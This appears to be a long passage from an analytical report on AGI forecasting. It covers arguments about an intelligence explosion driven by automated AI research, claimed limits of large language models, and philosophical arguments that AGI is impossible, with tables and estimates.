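Chan and colleagues start their argument from how quickly companies are handing AI research over to AI. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. AI research suits automation because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own work well. Chan and colleagues mention "tentative extrapolations" in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and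 they say the possibility of full automation within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously.

They then estimate that an automated workforce would be equivalent to 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

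Would so many researchers keep progress accelerating? Chan and colleagues consider four obstacles:

- Diminishing returns probably would not stop the acceleration, because the central estimates of r they use lie between 1.2 and 1.9.
- Shortages of compute or data might. The evidence on compute is mixed, and developers can replace human-written data most easily in fields where a program can check the answers.
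- Tasks that resist automation need not stop it if the rest of automation advances quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.
- Slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, could set a minimum time between generations. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it, but how far that can go is unclear.

If only diminishing returns mattered, the acceleration would be fast. Chan and colleagues' average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. From a current doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

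That result is less secure than the case for r being above 1. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own point that researchers duplicate each other's efforts. With the same r and a λ of 1, the highest value that Tadepalli's model allows, the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. Both figures also assume that AI already does all the research and that compute never limits experiments. Chan and colleagues state these assumptions and claim only that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion.

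### The reply from unknown bottlenecks

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls the expectation that leading models will soon achieve AGI "pure speculation". It argues that AI progress depends on many kinds of improvement, including model architecture, hardware, data and training environments, and that a bottleneck could appear in any of them or somewhere nobody has looked. An intelligence explosion may also require conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has made yet, for example in cognitive science. The paper also argues that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, so companies are relying on AI to find one on its own.

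Hattiangadi and colleagues overstate the opposing position when they write that Chan and colleagues predict full automation by 2028. The paper by Chan and colleagues treats full automation as a possibility and applies the 2028 date to projects lasting months. It also discusses several of the bottlenecks that Hattiangadi and colleagues list.

Unknown bottlenecks may exist, which is a reason to be uncertain about an intelligence explosion but doesn't justify confidence that one won't happen. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a hidden obstacle would prevent an explosion, and a 50% chance of an explosion if there is no such obstacle. The overall chance is then 10%. To lower it to 1%, they would have to be 98% sure of an obstacle that nobody has identified.

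Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people don't know how to. But AI may be able to find a method that people don't know. In autumn 2026, it solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Developers also find many improvements by trying changes, without a theory that predicts the result.

Hattiangadi and colleagues' best point is that there may be a conceptual bottleneck. Estimates of r come from improvements of a known kind, such as reaching the same test score with less compute. If AGI needs a different kind of idea, millions of automated researchers might make existing models far more efficient without finding that idea. METR's evidence does not rule this out, since it covers well-specified tasks. It does show that known bottlenecks had not prevented a substantial acceleration by October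 2026. Hattiangadi and colleagues could not take this evidence into account because they published the day before METR did.

### Telling gradual, rapid and bottlenecked acceleration apart

In a rapid acceleration, each doubling of software quality takes much less time than the last. In a gradual one, doublings shorten only slightly. In a bottlenecked acceleration, automation gives progress a push, but the pace then levels off or falls because something else is scarce. The model gives a rough idea of how different these would look a year after AI had taken over all the research, with chips held fixed and a first doubling of 4.5 months:

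| Type | Assumptions | Pace after a year, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 2.7 times |
| Gradual | λ = 1.2, β = 1 | 1.5 times |
| Bottlenecked | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01, but experiments count for half of research effort | 0.6 times |

The rapid and bottlenecked cases have the same returns to effort (r) and differ only in whether experiments are scarce, so a better estimate of r alone is not enough to tell them apart.

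The most useful evidence would be how long each doubling of software efficiency takes as AI labour increases and the compute for experiments stays roughly constant. If each doubling takes less time than the last, AI is speeding up its own development, and how quickly the doubling time falls shows whether the acceleration is rapid or gradual. If the doubling time stays the same or grows even as AI labour multiplies, there is a bottleneck.

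METR's comparison of two periods cannot yet distinguish gradual from rapid acceleration. It shows that the average pace rose after October 2025, but not whether it is still rising. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of its bottlenecks. METR's confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is also about as wide as the gap between gradual and rapid acceleration after a year. Distinguishing them would require several more measurements on the same index and experiment compute figures that only the companies have.

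## Do current methods face limits that more computing power cannot pass?

Some researchers think AGI is possible but that LLMs won't lead to it, however much computing power companies buy. They point to five weaknesses: LLMs lack a model of the physical world, fail on unfamiliar problems, don't learn on the job, make too many mistakes on long tasks, and depend on a finite supply of human text. Models have improved greatly on unfamiliar problems and long tasks since 2024. Physical skill and learning on the job remain the most serious gaps, and nobody has shown that either is permanent.

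This view leads to later forecasts for AGI because nobody can plan when an insight will come. If AGI needs three new ideas, one after another, and each takes an average of four years to find and develop, the expected wait is twelve years. If AI doubled the researchers' speed, the expected wait would be six years.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun left Meta to build an alternative to LLMs at his own company, AMI, for which he reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. He answers that people and animals have a world model, which lets them predict what their actions will do. He argues that an LLM agent responds to a situation without first predicting the result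 of its action.

LeCun also compares training data. A typical LLM learns from about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

By this count the child has received slightly more data than the LLM. But bytes are a poor measure of information, because most of what a child sees is almost identical to what she saw a second earlier. A shortage of video also cannot be the whole explanation. LeCun's slides describe V-JEPA 2, a model trained on a million hours of video, over sixty times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, and he still says that no robot comes close to a ten-year-old at clearing a table.

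His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A network that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess details that nobody could know, and when several outcomes are possible it tends to average them into a blur. JEPA predicts a summary of the next moment instead. One network, E, turns a camera image x into a list of numbers that describes the scene. A second network, P, takes that description and an action a, and predicts the description of the next image. Training reduces the error

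‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖².

E could bring this error to zero by giving every image the same description, so developers add a term that forces the descriptions to carry information. To plan, the system tests sequences of actions in its model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It can plan at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the higher-level plan might include going to the airport, and the lower-level plan would cover how to get a taxi.

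So far JEPA has worked mainly on small problems. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tested it on navigation, motion planning and moving objects. French Tech Journal (2026) reports that *H-JEPA* (2026) raised the success rate on a maze task from 18% to 73% by using an architecture that plans at three levels. However, FutureSearch notes that another October result from AMI's circle, on robot planning, used the laboratory's own test and did not include the leading LLMs. None of these results shows that LLMs couldn't do the same.

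A 2024 study, described in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), gives more direct evidence about language models. Researchers trained a model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi routes. The model gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had learned which turns usually follow which rather than an accurate map. The study shows that a model can predict well without a good map, but it doesn't show that larger models trained on more varied data never form one. LeCun's claim is also hard to test because the term "world model" is so loose. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that it has come to stand for everything current AI lacks.

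*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of everyday perception. It gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On the strictest score, a model passes a group only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers.

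Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Newer models score much higher on visual questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 31% on them, Fable 5.2 had 62%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had 90%. This is evidence against a fixed limit on vision, but weaker evidence against one on world models, because describing a photograph is easier than predicting what will happen when a robot moves its arm.

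### Unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail on those that don't. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, August 2024) collected the evidence for this view. Models that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A. GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic never rose above 10% once the numbers had five digits, which suggests that it had learned common sums rather than the method.

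Kannegieter also cited ARC, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help. The solver sees a few examples of how a pattern changes, works out the rule and applies it to a new pattern. In July 2024 the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%.

Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder versions, and AI has made rapid progress on both. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. The third version, released in March 2026, puts an AI agent into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this version with the standard test software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with a different set-up, called a provider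 adapter, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Both sides can find support in these scores. The contest winners ran offline. They used symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules, and programs that adapted to each puzzle while solving it. Their success fits the view that new ideas matter, because they did not simply scale up an LLM. But GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, did well on games designed to be unlike anything in its training data.

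In 2026 AI also solved mathematical problems that had no known solution for it to memorise:

- The cycle double cover conjecture concerns networks of points and lines, which both mathematicians and computer scientists study. It says that if no single line holds a network together, some set of loops runs along every line exactly twice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved it.
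- The generalised Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where certain functions equal zero, which determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. Kelly and colleagues cite a computer-checked proof from 2026. It includes the original Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needed a new insight.

These results refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat or slightly vary solutions they have seen. They don't show that AI is equally original in every field, because people had already stated these problems precisely and a program could check each step of a proof, so the AI could try many approaches and discard the failures. LeCun expects LLMs to do well in such fields. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, which 凤凰网 covered in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he argued that code and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is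 much harder to predict.

The failure that Marcus describes also still happens, though rarely. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of an altered question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These made up less than 1% of all answers, even though the questions were chosen because some model had already failed them.

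### Learning on the job

An LLM's internal values normally stay fixed after training. Unlike an employee who remembers last month's mistakes, it can therefore use new information only while that information is in its context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The Decoder reports that the gaps a panel of AI researchers identified in 2025 include continuous learning and a human-like memory of events.

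Developers get around this by letting models keep notes and summaries, which can help a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed older material to fit the context. The model's score tripled, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

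Part of the apparent inability to learn therefore came from a poor memory setup. But a job can last for years, much longer than a game. Notes help a model recall a fact, but they may not give it the skill that a surgeon or a salesperson gains from practice. Developers could regularly retrain a model on records of its own work, although new training can damage older skills. METR's time horizons and the ARC puzzles provide little evidence about this problem, because neither tests whether a model improves over months in the same job.

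### Mistakes on long tasks

Small error rates add up. If a model has a probability e of making a mistake at each step and never corrects one, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If the error rate per step is e, the model can complete about 0.69/e steps half the time, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the tasks it can handle. A model that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes can likewise handle tasks ten times as long.

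The formula shows that long tasks require very low error rates, but it gives no reason to think error rates will stop falling. If it were exact, the growth of METR's time horizons from an hour to a working week would mean uncorrected mistakes had become about forty times rarer.

Humanity's First Exam measures the same weakness on short questions. The five best models averaged 97% on single tries but only 86% on the strict score:

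| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. It does better because it fails repeatedly on a small number of questions. Those failures are easier to plan around than random ones if the user knows which questions cause them.

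People would not necessarily do better on the strict score. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed any question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Someone who made mistakes at random at that rate would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people for consistency, so their results don't show whether the best models are less reliable than people. But people and models did make different mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while models struggled with counting objects, which people find easy.

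The gap is clearer in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The supply of human text

Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data by about the same factor, so four times the compute calls for roughly twice the text. If compute grew fourfold each year for five years, the text needed would rise 32-fold, from LeCun's figure of 30 trillion tokens to nearly a quadrillion, and people do not write nearly that fast. Kannegieter quotes a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that gives 2028 as the median date for developers to run out of public human text.

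Kannegieter adds that the supply of training data could shrink if copyright holders win their lawsuits, and that text written by AI could contaminate what remains. Much expert knowledge was never written down. A master chef, for example, may be unable to explain what he does. Developers can have AI generate new training data, but they need a way to check whether it matches the real world.

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so reinforcement learning produces its own training material and the model can go beyond what people have written. Law, management and most sciences have no such automatic check, so a shortage of human text would hurt more there.

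A shortage of training data should eventually slow the fall in pretraining loss, but at OpenAI the fall has sped up since February 2026. This is good evidence that developers still have ways to improve pretraining. The evidence is weak for subjects that depend on human writing, because OpenAI measured the loss on computer code, where generated data is easiest to check. The shortage is also not forecast until 2028.

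### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

People who expect present methods to fail often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scholarly society. The association published it in March 2025 as part of a report by 24 researchers (AAAI 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

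*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes the survey's main result, that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The phrase covers more than LLMs, and the result is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI within five years if they thought the missing ideas would come quickly.

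The sample has weaknesses too. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% AI with a physical body, so the 76% may not reflect the views of all 475 people. The respondents also belonged to a society whose members study logic, planning and other methods that compete with neural networks for researchers' attention.

The survey is good evidence that scepticism was common among researchers in early 2025, but it can't show how many are still sceptical. Respondents had seen at most the first few reasoning models, and they answered before AI had solved ARC-AGI-2 or any of the mathematical problems of 2026.

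### Do "current methods" still mean one thing?

In 2020, scaling mostly meant training a larger network to predict more text. Leading systems now combine that training with reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning, software tools and stored notes. When AI produces a computer-checked proof, a symbolic program checks it, and many sceptics said neural networks would need this kind of program. In the AAAI survey, 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

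GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining loss, which suggests that sceptics were at least partly right to say that predicting text would not be enough. But the additions to text prediction arrived within a few years, and the core network is still an LLM. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, also consists of neural networks that learn by prediction, so if it succeeds, some people will call it a new paradigm and others the next step in deep learning.

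Arguments about the label can't settle anything, but specific results could:

| Claimed limit | Result that would count against it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the physical world | An LLM-based robot clears the table in a kitchen it has never seen, without special training | A JEPA system clearly beats the leading LLMs on a recognised test, and newer LLMs don't catch up |
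| Failure on unfamiliar problems | Models match people on a new kind of test as soon as it appears | Models fail each new test until developers train them for it |
| No learning on the job | A model improves as much over six months in a job as a new employee does | Better notes and longer contexts stop helping |
| Mistakes on long tasks | Success on real work catches up with success on benchmarks | Time horizons level off while compute keeps growing |
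| Finite human text | Models keep improving at the same pace in subjects without automatic checks | Progress continues in code and mathematics but stalls elsewhere |

Some of these limits would delay AGI more than others. AI research happens mostly on computers, so a model that can't clear a table could still help find the ideas that robots need. Poor learning on the job would be a more serious obstacle, because researchers build on what they learned from months of failed experiments. If that weakness persists, AI will speed up research less, and the missing ideas will take longer to find.

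## Why do some people say AGI will never be built?

A missing idea or a shortage of data might delay AGI by decades, but some people say it will never arrive, and they mean different things by that. Critics such as the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think the term is too vague to describe anything. Others have tried to prove that no computer could match a human mind, or that no method of learning from data could produce a computer that does. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer would not understand what it was doing, however well it performed. People might also decide not to build AGI. Only the attempted proofs, if they worked, would show that AGI is impossible, and all of them have gaps.

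### Is the concept empty?

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mainly suit the people who offer them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A popular product with no general ability could meet that definition.

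Hanna and Bender object even more to how people use the term "AGI". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has played down the emissions of AI systems on the grounds that AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think that promises of AGI helped win support for Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure, and for a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. These objections could be right even if AGI arrived next year.

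If "AGI" has no meaning, then neither does the claim that AGI will never be built. The objection that the term is meaningless is also much weaker once a forecaster states a test for AGI. For example, people can doubt that any system will pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test and still understand what passing it would mean.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a longer attack on the concept in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025. He calls AGI an unscientific myth that rests on three connected fallacies. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), from the institute Mueller directs, introduced an earlier version of the argument. The alleged fallacies are:

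- **General intelligence in machines.** Mueller thinks it is a mistake to suppose that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's.
- **Anthropomorphism.** People attribute goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation to machines that other people built.
- **Unlimited power.** People assume that a machine that calculates better than they do would gain control over physical resources and social institutions. Malone, who summarised the paper for Georgia Tech, gives the reply that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own.

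Only the point about general intelligence bears on whether AGI is possible, and it does not rule out AGI as most forecasters define it. A system could pass the expert panel's test with thousands of separate skills and no single faculty resembling human intelligence. The other two points concern how dangerous AGI would be. A machine could do an accountant's job even if it had no desires or depended on people for its electricity.

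### A proof that learning is intractable

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues make the most precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person may exist, but they argue that nobody could find it in practice by learning from data. They rule out human-like AI for "the next few decades or so", rather than forever.

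They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of situations and of what people do in them. She wants a program A that responds to a situation s with one of the behaviours a person might show there, a set called Bₛ. If B is the set of all possible behaviours, a program that picks at random succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Dr Ingenia has to do slightly better:

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

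Here n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, for example, the program has to beat chance by only one in a million. The other assumptions also make Dr Ingenia's task easier. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory, and she needs to find it only some of the time.

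Van Rooij and colleagues then prove that no method can do this in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a known puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees inputs labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to say which is true.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the puzzle's inputs as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
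3. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if it does not, there is none.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that no fast method can, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in the second step. The puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, and nothing connects them to human behaviour, so a method might learn how people behave and still fail on the puzzle. The proof therefore works only if Dr Ingenia's method must succeed on every such pattern. In that case it shows that some patterns are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

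Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images contain objects made of smaller parts. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, although programs have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

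Worst-case hardness means that every fast method fails on some instances of a problem, but a fast method may still work on the instances people care about. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two variables. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

A defender might reply that human behaviour includes hard patterns, because a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any calculation. But such a pattern may become easy to learn if the data include the written steps, and without them the task may become unreasonable. For example, neither a machine nor a person could predict messages that somebody encrypts with a secret random key.

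Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, so the question is open in theory. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will always expose large differences between AI and people. In Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions, people and models did make different mistakes. But the usual definitions of AGI require a system to perform well, not to resemble people, and a system can do a job well without making the mistakes people make.

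*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Hardness results of this kind depend on P ≠ NP or similar assumptions, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If those assumptions hold and no physical process can feasibly produce a creature with human language, humans are an almost impossibly lucky accident. This is a good reply to the claim that human-level language is infeasible by any route. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem concerns learning from examples of behaviour, because humans did not evolve through a process of learning from examples of human behaviour.

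### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that the mind is not a computer. The theorem applies to any formal system F, a fixed set of axioms and rules that a program could apply, that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

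Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the Gödel sentence G is true. They claimed that she can do the same for any consistent system somebody shows her, so her mind cannot be equivalent to any such system.

The standard reply is that the mathematician has established only a conditional statement:

if F is consistent, then G.

F can prove this statement too. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent. A formal system that captured everything a human mathematician could prove would be enormously complicated, and she might have no way to check that it is consistent. Her own reasoning may not be consistent either. Alan Turing discussed the objection in 1950. He accepted "that there are limitations to the powers of any particular machine" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009), but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect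 is free of them.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, AI could still do most human work, since very few jobs require recognising the Gödel sentence of a system that describes one's own mind. Ordinary computers also produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. Penrose's conclusion applies only to machines equivalent to today's computers. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that human thought may be another kind of computation, which a machine based on different physics might be able to perform.

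### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 criticism of early AI proved largely correct, gave a more general argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. When a child runs towards the road, an experienced driver sees at once what matters and reacts without looking up a rule. A program that works by rules needs another rule to tell it which facts matter, and then another for when to apply that one. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, and grow up in a world they share with others.

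The usual reply is that neural networks avoid the regress because they do not need explicit rules and instead learn from examples which features of a situation matter. Dreyfus later took networks more seriously, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. Experiments can test this prediction, and robots' poor physical skills still give it some support. It casts much more doubt on AGI if the definition includes manual work than if it covers only desk jobs.

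The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the frame problem of how a mind works out what an event changes and what stays the same. Solving it exactly is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy points out that Fodor does not claim people always solve the problem exactly, and a machine would not have to either.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since before ChatGPT that AGI is impossible. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that AGI must be able to hold a human conversation, and that machine learning "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue" outside very restricted contexts. Three years later ChatGPT could converse on almost any subject. Their prediction now looks wrong, unless coping with dialogue requires something that chatbots lack, though users rarely notice.

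Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives a broader argument. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out its steps, which come to this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Engineers can create human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
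4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith give two reasons why complex systems are hard to predict. The systems are "non-ergodic", meaning that averages over time and space lose essential information about them, and their behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith add that errors in an approximate model grow exponentially.

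Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies that they have shown only that current mathematics cannot model the brain perfectly. To show that no future mathematics could, they would need something like Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Instead they appeal to the opinions of two physicists, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and say that a solution would take a bigger discovery than calculus. Even the textbook they cite on complex systems rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible.

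Rapaport also denies that AGI has to emulate a brain. An emulation reproduces the brain's internal steps, while a simulation only has to give suitable outputs, by any method. People differ in intelligence, and AGI only needs to fall somewhere within the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, have to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but they do not have to be mathematically perfect.

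*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, whose errors grow over time. But a weather model that cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day three months from now can still produce realistic weather for that season. An AI lawyer likewise has to write a good contract, not the exact contract that a particular lawyer would have written.

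In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) answer two lines of criticism. In the theoretical one, critics cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, and the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject this argument. They have a point, because a suitable network may exist without any training method finding it, and the principle is not a proven law. But the failure of this argument would not prove that AGI is impossible.

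The other criticism of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that AI's test scores keep rising. They reply that many benchmarks are unreliable because answers leak into training data, the tests have flaws, and developers optimise for them. These problems are real but cannot explain how AI proved theorems that nobody had proved before. However, Landgrebe and Smith's main claim is about open-ended environments, which are much messier than mathematics. Models' failures on everyday tasks from Epoch AI's staff are better evidence for that claim, but they show only that those models could not yet do those tasks.

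### Performance without understanding

In 1980 Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man copies out the symbols the rules prescribe and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, because a computer, like the man, only follows rules for manipulating symbols.

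Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook, he would be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this.

A forecaster does not need to settle whether machines can understand. Searle's thought experiment assumes that the answers are perfect, so it cannot show that a machine will fail to give them. If a system diagnoses diseases more accurately than doctors, hospitals will have reason to use it whether or not it understands what a disease is. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines will ever have a will or consciousness, but a machine could lack both and still do every desk job well.

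Some critics think that a lack of understanding must eventually cause mistakes. Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller have argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. If that implies such a model will always get certain questions wrong, the claim is about performance, and researchers can test it by asking those questions.

### Choosing not to build it

People could refuse to ever build AGI, even if it is possible. Forecasters such as Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project already allow for some restraint by making their short timelines conditional on developers not slowing down.

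Restraint has worked for some technologies. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child. But few people want a clone, while AGI could be worth trillions of dollars to its builder. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so the number of companies and governments that would have to hold back is likely to grow.

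It is much more plausible that an agreement not to build AGI would delay it for a long time than that it would prevent it forever. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody broke the agreement, its chance of lasting N years would be 0.98ᴺ, which is 67% for twenty years, 36% for fifty and 13% for a hundred.

### Which claims would matter for policy?

| Claim | What it denies | What would follow for policy if it were true |
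|---|---|---|
| The term is empty (Hanna and Bender) | The label | Laws and contracts should name specific abilities or harms instead of "AGI" |
| AGI rests on three fallacies (Mueller) | Human-like general intelligence, machine motives and unlimited power | Separate rules for fields such as medicine and copyright would make more sense than one law for all AI |
| Learning human behaviour is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | The capability, for decades at least | Governments could stop preparing for AGI based on machine learning |
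| Minds go beyond formal systems (Lucas and Penrose) | Some mathematical insight, on ordinary computers | Very little, because most work does not need that insight |
| Skill needs a body and human needs (Dreyfus) | Human-level skill in machines without them | Skilled manual work would be safer from automation than desk work |
| Complex systems defy modelling (Landgrebe and Smith) | The capability, permanently | Governments could stop preparing for AGI of any kind |
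| Programs do not understand (Searle) | The inner life | It would affect whether people owe machines moral consideration, but not the effects on jobs or security |
| People will choose not to build it | That anyone will use the capability | Governments would have to make and enforce the choice |

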